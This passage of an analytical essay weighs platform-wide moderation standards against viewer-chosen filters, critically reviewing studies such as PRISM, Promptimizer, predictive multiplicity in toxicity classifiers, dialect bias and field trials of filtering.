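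The mistake is harder to correct than to make, because a flag lowers a threshold only when the post scored below it. If she flags the next violent post, which also scores 0.80, her threshold for violence does not move. The rule also applies to all ten dimensions at once. Suppose the user's thresholds for violence and insult are both 0.40 and, at the same learning rate, she flags a post that scores 0.80 for violence and 0.05 for insult. Her threshold for violence stays at 0.40, but her threshold for insult falls to 0.309, so the filter becomes stricter about insults, which the post barely contained.

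The weights cannot undo this, because Gajewska and colleagues calculate them from how much severity varies across the posts a user has seen. Two people who saw the same posts but flagged opposite ones would have the same weights.

The framework still did well in its main test. The researchers compared PRISM's decisions with 1,702 judgements by 100 annotators from a public hate-speech dataset, each with 10 to 25 ratings. They used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for hateful and neutral texts, so a filter can't score well by hiding everything.

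| System | Receives the user's profile? | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all users | No | 61.8 |
| Single language model | Yes | 74.5 |
| Full PRISM system | Yes | 81.5 |

Macro F1 rises by 19.7 points between the first and last rows. The abstract describes this as an improvement of up to 32% "in accuracy", but the 32% is a relative gain in macro F1. The profile accounts for 12.7 of the points, and dividing the work among several copies of the model accounts for the other 7.

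The rule for all users was a weak baseline. BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets, scored 80.5 on the same dataset without any personal information. Gajewska and colleagues took that score from another team's paper rather than running BERTweet on the same 1,702 judgements, so PRISM's one-point lead means little. A good classifier with one standard for everyone might have matched PRISM or fallen well short of it.

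The main test has the same weakness as the 86% result. The researchers don't describe separating the ratings used to build profiles from those used to test them, and 1,702 judgements from 100 people is about what one would expect if they had used all the ratings for both. A later experiment is more convincing because they built each profile from a person's first few ratings and tested it on the rest. The personalised systems scored above 61.8 after as few as two ratings. However, nobody had more than 25 ratings, and the framework does not treat a profile as fully reliable until it has 100.

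PRISM caught 750 of the 752 texts that annotators considered hateful, but it also hid 311 of the 950 they considered neutral. Gajewska and colleagues defend this balance by arguing that exposure to harmful content usually harms people more than losing some harmless posts. In their test, 44% of the texts were hateful, far more than on most sites. If 5% of a user's feed were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, about 86% of the posts PRISM hid would be ones the user had no objection to.

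### Writing the standard in words

With a language model, a user can replace the numbers with a written instruction, such as "hide jokes about my disability, but keep posts where disabled people joke about themselves". She has to know what she wants and put it into words, though, and many people find it easier to judge an example than to state a rule.

*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) builds a filter from a short description the user writes and 20 comments the user labels, chosen mainly because the model gave inconsistent answers about them. The software turns the description and labels into a longer instruction with separate lists of what to catch and what to leave alone. When the filter makes a mistake, the user can explain what went wrong or review a group of similar mistakes, and then choose among proposed rewrites of the instruction.

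The researchers tested this with 16 people, half of whom built a filter for political hate speech and half one for comments about food culture. Each person also labelled 100 further comments that the software had not used, so this study, unlike the two above, clearly kept its test data separate. The filters agreed with their creators on 57% of these comments at first and 64% after three rounds of corrections. A fully automatic method reached 63%, which was not significantly different. All 16 people preferred the interactive version, mostly because it gave them more control. The reported F1 scores are higher than the reported precision and recall should allow, so accuracy is the safer measure.

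An accuracy of 64% is low for a filter that its user has just spent time correcting. Inconsistent labels may partly explain it, since no filter can perfectly match someone who would label the same comment differently tomorrow. In a second study, ten YouTube creators used the method for three weeks to manage comments on their channels. One had thought he knew what he wanted to catch, but found while labelling that "I myself don't have very clearly formed preferences".

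The creators built 41 filters, 23 of them for unwanted comments such as hate speech, sarcasm and spam. The filters failed most clearly when they needed information that wasn't in the comment. One creator asked her filter to catch personal attacks, meaning attacks on her, but it caught insults between two other people. Another wanted to remove irrelevant comments, but the filter had no information about what was in the video. The language model cost Wang and colleagues $20–30 per creator per week, partly because they ran each comment through it five times and took a majority vote. They used an OpenAI model from 2023, and newer ones would probably cost less.

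A user can also paste a few examples into the prompt instead of making corrections. This technique, called in-context learning, changes a language model's answers without retraining it. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025) tested how few examples it takes. The researchers gave a model general examples of harmless comments, along with spam and negative comments labelled as harmful. To simulate a user who wanted to see toxic comments, they added some labelled "benign". One or two of these were enough when there were few general examples. As the number of general examples grew, the model increasingly went back to blocking toxic comments. But with eight of the user's examples, a written definition and 128 general examples, it allowed about 99% of toxic comments.

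Adding the user's examples can also make the model worse at blocking similar texts. Including one altered copy of a toxic text raised the share of further altered copies that the model blocked from 93% to over 99%, even when the alterations were heavy. But with spam, including four heavily altered copies lowered the share to below 90%, possibly because the copies had too little in common.

These experiments switched whole categories on or off according to labels in public datasets. They did not test whether the model could follow one person's preferences, such as accepting crude insults between friends but not insults about weight. When Zhang and colleagues tested the underlying filter on posts from Mastodon, a decentralised social network, its F1 fell from 0.887 on the public datasets to 0.795, and it wrongly flagged about 20% of harmless posts. Using examples from Mastodon with a written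 reason for each label raised F1 to 0.875 and cut false alarms to about 2%, but the filter then missed 20% of harmful posts.

### What a sensitivity profile reveals

A service with a slider has to store one number about each user. PRISM stores ten thresholds and ten weights for each user in a database and includes parts of this profile in its prompts to a language model. One example prompt for the sociologist includes "This user is highly sensitive to identity attacks (threshold: 0.2)". Gajewska and colleagues used OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1-mini, so a product built the same way could send details of what upsets each user to a second company.

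Demographic traits only weakly predict how strict someone will be, so a user's general strictness reveals little about who she is. A record of the posts she has hidden reveals much more. If she hides every joke about eating disorders, an employee or a hacker who saw the record might draw conclusions about her health, correctly or not. A harasser who obtained it would have a list of things likely to hurt her. People with the most reason to want a precise filter, such as past targets of abuse, would also be harmed most by a leak.

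Filters that rely on demographic traits require users to disclose their religion or sexuality for little gain in accuracy.

Keeping the filter on the user's own device would remove much of the risk. Zhang and colleagues used openly available models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a good personal computer. They call their method privacy-preserving, but it protects privacy only if the user or someone she trusts runs the model. If an app sends her examples to a company's server with every post it checks, the company learns her preferences.

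Gajewska and colleagues suggest letting users subscribe to ready-made profiles from civil-society organisations, mainly to spare users the work of building their own. The service would then need to record only which profile a user had chosen. Even that record could be sensitive, for instance if the profile came from a group for survivors of domestic abuse.

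## The case for one standard across a platform

A platform with a single standard doesn't need to record what upsets each user, so it avoids the privacy problem of personal filters. Defenders of a single standard also argue that it is more predictable, treats similar cases the same way, is easier to challenge, and lets everyone in a conversation see the same thing.

These arguments use "uniform" in three senses. A platform has a uniform rule if it applies the same wording or threshold to every text. It has uniform outcomes if equally offensive texts get the same result, whoever wrote them. It has uniform procedures if everyone whose text it hides gets the same notice, reasons and chance to appeal. A news site that hides every comment with a toxicity score of 0.8 or more has a uniform rule, but it could still hide one group's harmless comments twice as often as another's.

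### Knowing in advance what is allowed

One argument for a single standard is that people who post comments usually want them read, so they should be able to find out beforehand what would get a comment hidden. One published rule makes this possible. If viewers choose their own thresholds, the same comment reaches some readers and not others, and the writer doesn't know their settings. Coral's warning to commenters, for example, relies on each site having one threshold.

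In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) base a similar demand on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 member countries. The treaty allows restrictions on expression only if they are necessary and set out in law. It binds states, not companies, but the researchers use it to assess private moderation.

Users can know a rule without knowing how a platform will apply it. "No personal attacks" leaves open whether "you clearly haven't read the article" is an attack. A numerical threshold is exact but gives a writer even less guidance, since few people would guess that Perspective scored "holy shit, you are perfect!" at 0.83. A platform can make its decisions easier to predict by publishing examples and letting people test drafts. Written rules may also help the software. In *The Gray Area* (2026), a study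 of disagreement among Reddit moderators, a language model matched the moderators' decisions more often on topics specific to a community, possibly because its instructions included that community's rules. The model showed no such gain on borderline content such as subtle trolling.

Those rules belonged to individual communities, and predictability doesn't require anything broader. Drivers cope with speed limits that change from road to road because each road has a sign. The argument supports a public, stable rule within each space, but it is only a weak reason for one rule across the whole platform. A service with personal filters could also make outcomes somewhat more predictable by telling a writer that, say, 30% of readers would not see her draft.

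### Treating like cases alike

A fair platform should treat two people who post equally offensive comments the same way. A single rule seems to guarantee this, whereas personal filters might show one comment to 9,000 readers and the other to 4,000. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that links consistent moderation to greater trust in platforms.

But a platform usually applies its rule through a model, so it treats similar texts alike only if the model gives them similar scores. Gomez and colleagues tested one way this can fail, called predictive multiplicity, in which models that are equally accurate overall can classify the same text differently.

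Training a model involves random choices, which a programmer fixes by picking a number, called a seed, that has nothing to do with toxicity. The researchers took two widely used open toxicity classifiers and repeated the final stage of training with different seeds, 40 times for one and 20 times for the other. They kept the copies whose performance was statistically indistinguishable from the original's and compared how they classified texts from four datasets.

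| Classifier | Copies kept | Texts on which any two copies disagree | Average disagreement between two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen-RoBERTa | 35 | 34.2% | 8.4% |
| RoBERTa-Toxicity-Classifier | 18 | 23.9% | 6.9% |

Gomez and colleagues overstate the first result when they liken it to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases. A text counts towards the 34% even if only one of the 35 copies classifies it differently from the rest, and on a typical disputed text, about 5 copies disagreed with the other 30. The figure can only rise as researchers add copies, so the two classifiers' figures are not comparable.

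The last column is a better guide to what a platform faces. A different random seed would have changed about one in twelve of the first classifier's verdicts. The texts came from datasets designed to be difficult, so the share of changed verdicts is probably much smaller on ordinary comments. But even one in a thousand would mean 500,000 a day for a service as busy as Perspective was in 2021.

Disagreement among the annotators explains only part of this. The copies gave conflicting results more often on texts that had divided the annotators, but also on some that the annotators had judged unanimously. The rate of conflict also varied with the group being attacked. For the first classifier, it was about 35% for texts attacking LGBTQ people and 30% for texts attacking women or men. For the second, it was more than twice as high for racist texts as for texts attacking women or men.

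A platform normally runs one copy of a model, so two people who post identical comments get identical results. But when two comments are alike under the rule and worded differently, the random seed can determine which one the software hides, which is unfair. The platform also can't honestly tell the person whose comment was hidden that the rule required it, since an equally good model would have left the comment up. Gomez and colleagues consider this a procedural wrong even when the decision is correct.

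Defenders of a single standard can reply that multiplicity can be partly fixed. A platform could run several copies, follow the majority, and send closely split texts to a human. If 5 of 35 copies dissent, a vote among a new set would almost never come out differently. Evidence from other fields is encouraging. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a medical study that trained 1,500 models, found fewer conflicts among larger, more accurate models, and fewer still when groups of models could decline to answer. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the problem "may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests", because competing models' predictions can overlap heavily.

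Personal filters are also subject to multiplicity. A classifier trained on 20 of one user's ratings probably depends more on chance than one trained on a million ratings from many people. Multiplicity therefore weakens the claim that a uniform rule produces uniform outcomes, but it isn't a reason to prefer personalization. The consequences of mistakes do differ somewhat. When a platform's only model wrongly blocks a post, the speaker loses every reader, whereas with separately trained personal filters, a post wrongly blocked for one reader could still reach others.

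### Whose harmless words get flagged

Some mistakes repeatedly affect the same people. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, recount the best-known early finding, by Sap and colleagues in 2019. Models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The annotators contributed to this, since they became less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them its likely dialect. Another team found a bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on five datasets.

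Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, caused similar trouble. In the 2021 HateCheck test, four models recognised only about 18% to 40% of these uses as harmless, although they almost always recognised harmless swearing as such. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, attribute the difference to training data, in which friendly swearing is common but friendly uses of slurs are rare.

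A uniform threshold carries a model's dialect bias into moderation decisions. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used open model, gave African American English toxicity scores that averaged 1.8 times those of standard American English. If dialect raised a remark's score from 0.5 to 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 would hide that remark but leave the standard version visible. Ghimire considers the apparently neutral threshold the greater concern because it turns skewed scores into discrimination.

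Commercial services had the same weakness in 2024, when Hartmann and colleagues audited tools from Amazon, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers replaced words for minority groups with words for the corresponding majority and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average. A Google service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although only half were toxic. The tools also missed much hate expressed without slurs. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless sentences in a partly machine-written dataset, but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. A filter can therefore remove a group's harmless posts and still let through attacks on that group.

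Newer language models have reduced this problem but not eliminated it. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) tested five of them on posts containing LGBTQ slurs. When the author belonged to the group, gender-queer annotators agreed with at most 40% of a model's decisions to flag a post as harmful. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's classification changed when researchers indicated the speaker's ethnicity, either explicitly or through dialect. Larger models changed their classifications less often.

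A model can also show hidden bias without showing overt bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier work in which models such as GPT-4 portrayed African Americans positively when a prompt named their race, but associated them with negative traits when only the dialect implied it. A test that only inserts the word "Black" could miss this bias.

Sabadin and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, testing five open systems, including two current guard models, in eleven languages. They measured whether each system could rank harmful texts above similar-looking harmless ones about as accurately as a native speaker could tell them apart. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, it could not. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages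 grew. The comparison did not include the largest commercial models, which might do better.

Equal outcomes might therefore require different rules for different dialects, such as a more lenient threshold for African American English. The platform would then have to guess who speaks the dialect, and Sabadin and colleagues warn that leniency towards a dialect also lets through more abuse aimed at its speakers. Correcting the toxicity scores would be better, and would also help people who use personal thresholds.

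### Challenging a decision and checking the system

Under a single standard, speakers have a decision they can appeal. When a platform hides a comment from everyone, the speaker can point to the rule and ask a human to review the decision, but if 3,000 users' filters each hide it, there is no one decision to reverse. A single system is also easier to audit. Hartmann and colleagues tested the five services without access to their internals by submitting matched sentences, in more than five million queries, and comparing the scores. An auditor of personal filters would need to repeat such tests across many users' settings.

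It is less clear that a speaker deserves an appeal against someone else's filter. Nobody owes a stranger their attention, and a person who mutes a rude colleague doesn't have to let the colleague contest it. This objection is persuasive when the viewer chose the setting, but much weaker when the company chose it and the viewer never changed it, or when the filter hid a harmless comment that the viewer would have wanted to read.

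A public rule can also hide how a platform reaches its decisions. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems the same 1.3 million artificial sentences, most of them hateful statements about 125 groups. Mistral's tool gave hateful sentences about "woke people" an average score of 0.943, while OpenAI's gave them 0.417. The systems may use the scale differently, so their decisions may not differ by as much. But their cutoffs also differed, at about 0.63 for Mistral's tool and 0.40 for OpenAI's. The researchers had to infer these cutoffs from the results because the companies gave little information about them.

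The systems disagreed more clearly about slurs in friendly sentences. For statements of the form "All [slur] are great people" with racial slurs against Black people, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores from 0.855 to 0.998, and OpenAI's moderation tool gave scores from 0.018 to 0.142. A forum that replaced one with the other could start making opposite decisions without changing its published rule. Newer models have since replaced some of those tested, but every site that must find a substitute before Perspective closes still faces this problem.

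A platform therefore needs to do more than publish its rule. Gomez and colleagues want companies to report how often equally accurate models would have disagreed, since nobody can detect this multiplicity by examining one model. A platform would also need to tell users when it changes models, give reasons for its decisions and provide an appeal to someone able to overturn them. It could apply most of these procedures uniformly even if its communities or users set different thresholds. For instance, a viewer could appeal a wrong prediction about her own taste. The argument requires one rule only where one decision removes a text for everyone.

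### Seeing the same conversation

People in a conversation often need to know what the others have read. Suppose Ana insults a neighbour on a residents' forum, and Ben objects. A resident whose filter hid Ana's comment sees Ben getting angry for no apparent reason. Carla sees both comments but can't tell whether the residents who stayed silent read the insult and let it pass or never saw it. With one standard for the forum, she could assume that they could see every comment she could.

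Most platforms don't provide this shared view even without toxicity filters, because they rank posts differently for each person and let users block and mute one another. A forum could replace a hidden comment with a notice that readers can click to see the comment. The notice would explain Ben's reply to the puzzled resident, but Carla still wouldn't know who had opened the comment. That matters when residents have to settle a dispute together, but hardly at all when strangers scroll through unrelated videos.

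Unlike the arguments from predictability and appeals, this one requires the same outcome for every viewer, but only within a conversation. A standard set by the forum would therefore work as well as one set by the company. The argument also doesn't favour strictness, because residents see the same conversation whether the forum hides Ana's comment from everyone or from no one.

### Whose standard it is

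A company may present its standard as the view of its community or of reasonable people generally. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) provides data for checking such a claim directly. The data come from the news portal AOL, where the company OpenWeb moderates comments. In a survey, 863 registered users judged ten real comments, two each for violence, hate speech, sexual content, personal attacks and doxxing (exposing someone's private information). OpenWeb's AI system and a paid moderator had already dealt with each comment.

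| Who decided | Share of decisions to publish | Agreement with users' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 66% | n/a |
| AI system | 70% | 65% |
| Professional moderators | 50% | 54% |

Individually, 523 users agreed more with the AI system, 118 agreed more with the professionals, and 222 agreed equally with both. Publishing all ten comments would have matched 66% of the users' decisions, slightly more than the AI system did, so this result doesn't show that the system understood the users' values. The AI system's decision to publish was also provisional, because a moderator checked the comment afterwards.

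The users' disagreement with each other matters more. The best possible single standard, which would follow the majority of users on every comment, would have matched only about 67% of their individual decisions. On one of the hate-speech comments, users split almost exactly in half.

Many users who agreed that a comment was toxic still disagreed about removing it. Users explained 38% of their decisions to publish by saying the comment was not toxic, and 35% by saying it was toxic but not enough to remove. Age, gender, education, ethnicity and activity on the site together explained at most about 3% of the variation in whether users sided with the AI system or the professionals. These results come from volunteers whom OpenWeb recruited for its own survey, and who judged ten comments without seeing the threads. The exact percentages would change with other comments, but Barnoy has good reason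 to warn against treating users, software or professionals as interchangeable.

When the overruled people do belong to a particular group, majority labels can erase their judgement almost completely. Suppose a group makes up 10% of annotators, and five annotators chosen at random rate each comment. None of the five will belong to the group for 59% of comments, and group members will be the majority for fewer than 1%. If every member recognises a coded slur and nobody else does, the majority label will be "harmless" for more than 99% of the comments that use it. Collecting a million more labels the same way would only make the model more confident in the wrong answer, as in the earlier example of the text outvoted eight to two.

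The other annotators can also be biased. Sabadin and colleagues cite 2022 research which found that the more strongly annotators endorsed racist beliefs, the less likely they were to call anti-Black language toxic, and the more likely they were to see toxicity in African American English. If such annotators outvote Black annotators, the resulting standard will miss more of the abuse that Black users read and wrongly flag more of what they write in African American English.

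A defender of one standard can accept all this and still reject majority labels. Platforms could give targeted groups seats on a jury, or act when a chosen minority objects, and apply that rule to everyone. The standard could then be legitimate because the company explained it, applied it consistently and heard appeals, even if many users would have drawn the line elsewhere. This is a better answer to the complaint that uniformity silences minorities than to disagreements about crude jokes. If half the readers of a forum enjoy such jokes and half would rather not see them, a single standard overrules one half whoever is on the jury.

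## The case for letting each viewer choose

Crude jokes that half a forum's readers enjoy and half would rather avoid are an easy case for personal settings, because both halves can have what they want. Defenders of viewer-chosen thresholds can build a general argument on that case:

1. People differ in what offends them, and for many texts no single answer suits everyone.
2. Each viewer knows her own tolerance better than a company does.
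3. Hiding a text from one person restricts speech less than removing it for everyone.
4. Therefore, if a text's only fault is that it offends some of its readers, each viewer should decide whether to see it.

The conclusion applies only to texts that offend. A credible death threat or a post giving out someone's home address can do harm even if no reader is upset by it.

### Offence that people can avoid

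The philosophical basis for this argument comes largely from the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. In *Offense to Others* (1985), he asked when a state may criminalize conduct that offends people without harming them. He proposed weighing the seriousness of the offence against the reasonableness of the conduct. An offence is more serious if it is intense, long-lasting and would affect most people. It is less serious if witnesses can easily avoid it or knowingly risked it. The conduct is more reasonable if it matters to the person doing it or has social value, and less reasonable if they could just as well do it elsewhere or are acting out of spite.

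Feinberg used the term "reasonable avoidability" for how easily someone can escape offensive material. He imagined a bus passenger whose fellow passengers do one disgusting or insulting thing after another. She could get off, but she would be late, and that is too much to ask of her. If the same material were in a book, she could close it.

A social media feed falls between the two. The reader can leave, but she doesn't know what a post contains until she reads it, and by then it may have already offended her. A filter that works makes the feed more like the book. By Feinberg's test, that makes the offence less serious and weakens the case for removing the post for everyone.

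Feinberg's test has limits here. Avoiding the offence has to be reasonable, and it isn't reasonable to expect a woman to stop reading replies to her own posts. A slider also doesn't account for spite, so it may treat a joke between friends and an insult meant to wound in the same way. Finally, Feinberg was writing about criminal punishment. Deleting a post does much less to the speaker, so a company may need less justification for it.

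Feinberg gave little weight to unusual sensitivities, since the law can't ban whatever upsets the most easily upset person. Personal settings can accommodate these sensitivities. For *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) interviewed 12 people with such sensitivities, including one with a phobia of jewellery and one who found pregnancy announcements painful after a miscarriage. No platform could reasonably ban either subject, but a filter could help both people without affecting anyone else. The same reasoning applies to someone who finds even mild insults hard to bear.

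### Is the viewer the best judge?

People's disagreement about a text doesn't prove that all their judgements are equally good. Someone who is untroubled by a coded slur may not recognise it. When participants in the survey by Kumar and colleagues did not want to see a comment, they usually thought nobody should be able to post it, so their objections were often more than a private taste. A defender of personal settings can reply that a wish about one's own reading deserves more weight than a wish about what strangers read. For example, disliking swearing is no reason to stop others from swearing at each other. The reply is less convincing when the strangers are reading an attack on the person who objects.

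Viewers plausibly know their own tolerance best when their reactions are very personal. One of Rashed and Jahanbakhsh's interviewees feared centipedes so much that a picture of brain coral in her son's book set off the same response, which no company would have guessed. But people often learn what bothers them only when they see it, and their tolerance changes. The same woman described using social media as "Russian roulette" and said her use depended on how much risk she could take that day.

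These difficulties don't refute the claim, because a viewer with only a rough idea of her limits may still choose better than a company choosing for millions of people.

Another argument for letting a viewer choose is autonomy. Her attention is her own, so the decision is hers even if she makes it badly. If software learns to predict her reactions better than she can, the argument from knowledge favors letting the software decide, but autonomy still requires that she be able to see what the software is doing, change it and switch it off.

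### Counting the readers who lose out

Suppose a post has 1,000 potential readers and 200 of them object to it. Removing the post denies it to 800 willing readers, while leaving it up exposes the 200 who object. Personal filters can do better than either policy even if they make mistakes. If they wrongly hide the post from 10% of willing readers and fail to hide it from 30% of unwilling ones, 80 willing readers miss it and 60 unwilling readers see it, for a total of 140 wrong results.

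| Readers who object | Leave the post up | Remove it for everyone | Personal filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 950 | 110 |
| 200 | 200 | 800 | 140 |
| 900 | 900 | 100 | 280 |

With these error rates, personal filters do best when opinion is divided. When hardly anyone objects, they make more mistakes than having no filter, and when nearly everyone objects, removing the post makes the fewest mistakes. The counts treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad and ignore anyone affected by the post who doesn't read it. Someone who thinks silencing a speaker is much worse than offending a reader would favour removal less often than the table suggests.

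Even if 900 readers object, personal filters leave the speaker 90 willing readers, while removal leaves none. The speaker has little claim to the objectors' attention, provided they chose their own filters.

### Dials and ridicule

In 2019, Jigsaw released Tune, a browser extension that let users set how much toxicity they saw in comments. Its dial ranged from showing every comment to a "zen mode" that hid them all. C.J. Adams, Tune's product manager, wrote in the announcement that it wasn't meant for direct targets of harassment, because seeing direct threats can be vital to their safety. Tune was therefore mainly for bystanders who wanted to read comments with less toxicity.

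Two years later the chip maker Intel presented Bleep, which used AI to filter abuse from voice chat in video games. It had a slider for each of several categories, such as misogyny and aggression, and a separate switch for the n-word. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the reaction. Vice reported in a headline that Bleep "Lets Users Opt In for 'Some' Racism", and a Twitter user asked why players should bear the burden of filtering. But a trans woman who regularly heard transphobia and misogyny while gaming welcomed the chance to bleep the words instead of muting people one at a time.

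Some of the ridicule of Bleep was about its labels, which had users choose how much abuse to hear. Twitch, a streaming service, had a similar five-level control for chat, but its users chose how much to filter out. Jhaver and colleagues note that it met no such outcry. Better labels would not answer the deeper complaint that a slider presents an attack on someone as a matter of taste.

Larger platforms offer simpler controls. *Ignorance is not Bliss* (Heung, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Instagram's sensitive content setting, which starts at "normal" and lets users choose "more" or "less". Tumblr and Bluesky have separate settings for different categories of content, and users can choose to show posts, hide them, blur them or put a warning on them. Warnings fit the autonomy argument well because viewers can decide post by post whether to look.

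### What users say they want

Americans are divided about personal settings. *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?* (Jhaver and Zhang, 2023) found that 52.4% of about 980 adults surveyed preferred a personal setting to platform-wide moderation for hate speech. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about three percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. Strong supporters of free speech were more likely to favour personal settings, and people who thought such posts harmed others were less likely to do so.

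Jhaver and colleagues studied how people cope with moderation controls by interviewing 24 social media users while they tried four of them on a simulated feed of 30 comments. The controls were an on/off toggle for toxicity, a word filter, a slider for how toxic a comment had to be before it disappeared, and a slider for how many toxic comments to remove.

None of the four controls worked well for everyone. Two people said the toggle left the feed far too positive. The word filter was the easiest to understand, but it ignored context, and an Australian pointed out that a word many people find obscene is usually harmless where he lives. With the sliders, it was unclear what "toxic" meant, and one man couldn't see why the software ranked one insult as worse than another. Example comments helped people understand the levels but also showed them the kind of thing they were trying to avoid.

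These results may even overstate how well the sliders work. The researchers used only comments whose five toxicity ratings fell within one point of each other, which left out the disputed comments that make personal settings attractive. Users would probably have found the levels more confusing on a real feed.

Many interviewees were also reluctant to filter strictly because they feared missing something important, and some wanted to know what people were angry about. A few thought the tools shouldn't exist, because everyone ought to be more open-minded. This last view is an objection to the autonomy argument itself, since it gives other people a say in what a viewer must be willing to hear.

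Heung and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 23 disabled people. Most preferred switches for particular types of ableist comment over a single dial for ableism. One man found patronising comments more draining than outright hate speech, which he could block. One woman answered patronising comments with a joke, but felt unsafe when strangers made sexual remarks about her disability. A dial that ranked all ableist comments by severity could not suit them both.

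Participants also worried that a filter would hide what their friends write, since many of those friends describe themselves with words such as "cripple". Several wanted to exempt accounts they chose. This would let viewers supply context that the software lacks, but they would have to keep the list up to date.

### The work of choosing

Every refinement of this kind gives the viewer more to do. One woman Jhaver and colleagues interviewed used social media to unwind during her lunch break and didn't want to spend the break configuring filters, because "this is supposed to be fun!" Another felt very uncomfortable typing the n-word into a word filter, even though blocking it would require that.

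A system that relies on personal choice gives the most work to the victims of abuse, since a person whom nobody attacks can leave every setting alone. A disabled content creator told Heung and colleagues that she was "constantly updating" her word filters with new variations of ableist phrases. She had also seen someone evade blocks by opening one account after another, the latest named "Ihatewheelchairs4". By Feinberg's test, it is doubtful that victims of such abuse can reasonably avoid the offence.

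FilterBuddy lets YouTube creators import whole categories of offensive terms and edit the lists, and some interviewees wanted to borrow filters from friends. Ready-made filters reduce the typing, but someone still has to maintain the lists, and the user has to decide whose judgement to trust.

Filtering does nothing for targets who need to see what people are saying about them. One woman interviewed by Jhaver and colleagues had received rape threats and wanted such messages left visible as a warning of danger offline. Participants in the study by Heung and colleagues made the same point about death threats, and the researchers recommend that a filter notify the user when it catches one. This would improve on Tune, but the software would have to distinguish serious threats from abuse that the user can safely ignore.

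Most of Jhaver and colleagues' interviewees wanted both personal controls and a platform that removed the worst material for everyone. The researchers agree, and warn that making filtering entirely the user's job will widen the gap between people who can configure a filter and people who can't.

### What happens when toxic posts disappear

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of a toxicity filter. They recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension. The extension recorded everyone's activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it hid text with a toxicity score above 0.3 on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen group, without telling them when it started. It hid 7% of posts, comments and replies, and the average toxicity of what the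 group saw was 73% lower than in the control group.

People in the filtered group used the three platforms a little less. On Facebook they spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (about 9%) and saw 27% fewer advertisements. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. A platform that offers an effective filter may therefore lose revenue to competitors that don't offer one.

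Posts and comments by people in the filtered group also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. In a revision dated May 2026, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still report all three effects. If the effect on writing is real, each viewer's choice also affects other people. A viewer who turns her filter off may write more toxic comments, which others then have to read or filter.

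*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) covers two much larger randomised trials, with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. One relied on users' reports to identify offensive comments, and the other used a classifier to score posts and comments as people wrote them. Users saw less offensive content but behaved no differently. The browser extension may have had more effect because it removed an unusually large amount of toxicity, equivalent to moving a typical user to the least exposed 2%. The Nextdoor trials are probably the better guide to an ordinary filter on a working platform, and they suggest that one viewer's choice has little effect on what she writes.

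The researchers chose the threshold in the extension experiment, so the results can't show how people respond to a filter they set themselves. They are still relevant to whether viewers know what is good for them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue that someone can dislike a toxic post and still be unable to resist the argument underneath it. They therefore reject the inference an economist might draw from the drop in use, that the filter made people worse off.

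In a survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. There was no such difference for posts that were only profane, which people found more entertaining than the clean versions. People may click out of curiosity, so if a filter that learns from behaviour treats every click as a sign of tolerance, it will show a user more of what she clicks on, including posts she would rather not have seen. The settings she chooses deliberately may reflect her preferences better than her clicks do.

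### Rewriting posts for each viewer

Hiding a whole post can also hide something the viewer wants to see. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh propose altering the post instead, and built DIY-MOD, a browser extension for Reddit, to do it. The user describes what she wants to avoid and answers questions that narrow the description. When a post matches, a language model predicts which three changes would suit her best. The software tries them, and a model scores the results for how natural they look, how much meaning they preserve, how well they protect the user, and whether they trivialise a sensitive subject. The user sees the version with the best score.

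The software might blur a spider in an image or turn it into a leaf. It can also blur words in a text post, put a warning over the post or rewrite a passage. A badge marks every altered post, and the user can click to see the original. Everyone else sees the post unchanged.

Fifteen people tried the extension for about an hour each, and many said it gave them more control. Twelve of them later compared pairs of altered posts. They preferred the software's first choice to one of its other high-ranking candidates for 79% of texts and 63% of images, where chance would give 50%. This shows that the software could often pick the better of two alterations, but not that people would rather have an altered post than a hidden one. The extension is expensive to run, since a batch of 25 Reddit posts can require up to 250 calls to commercial AI models.

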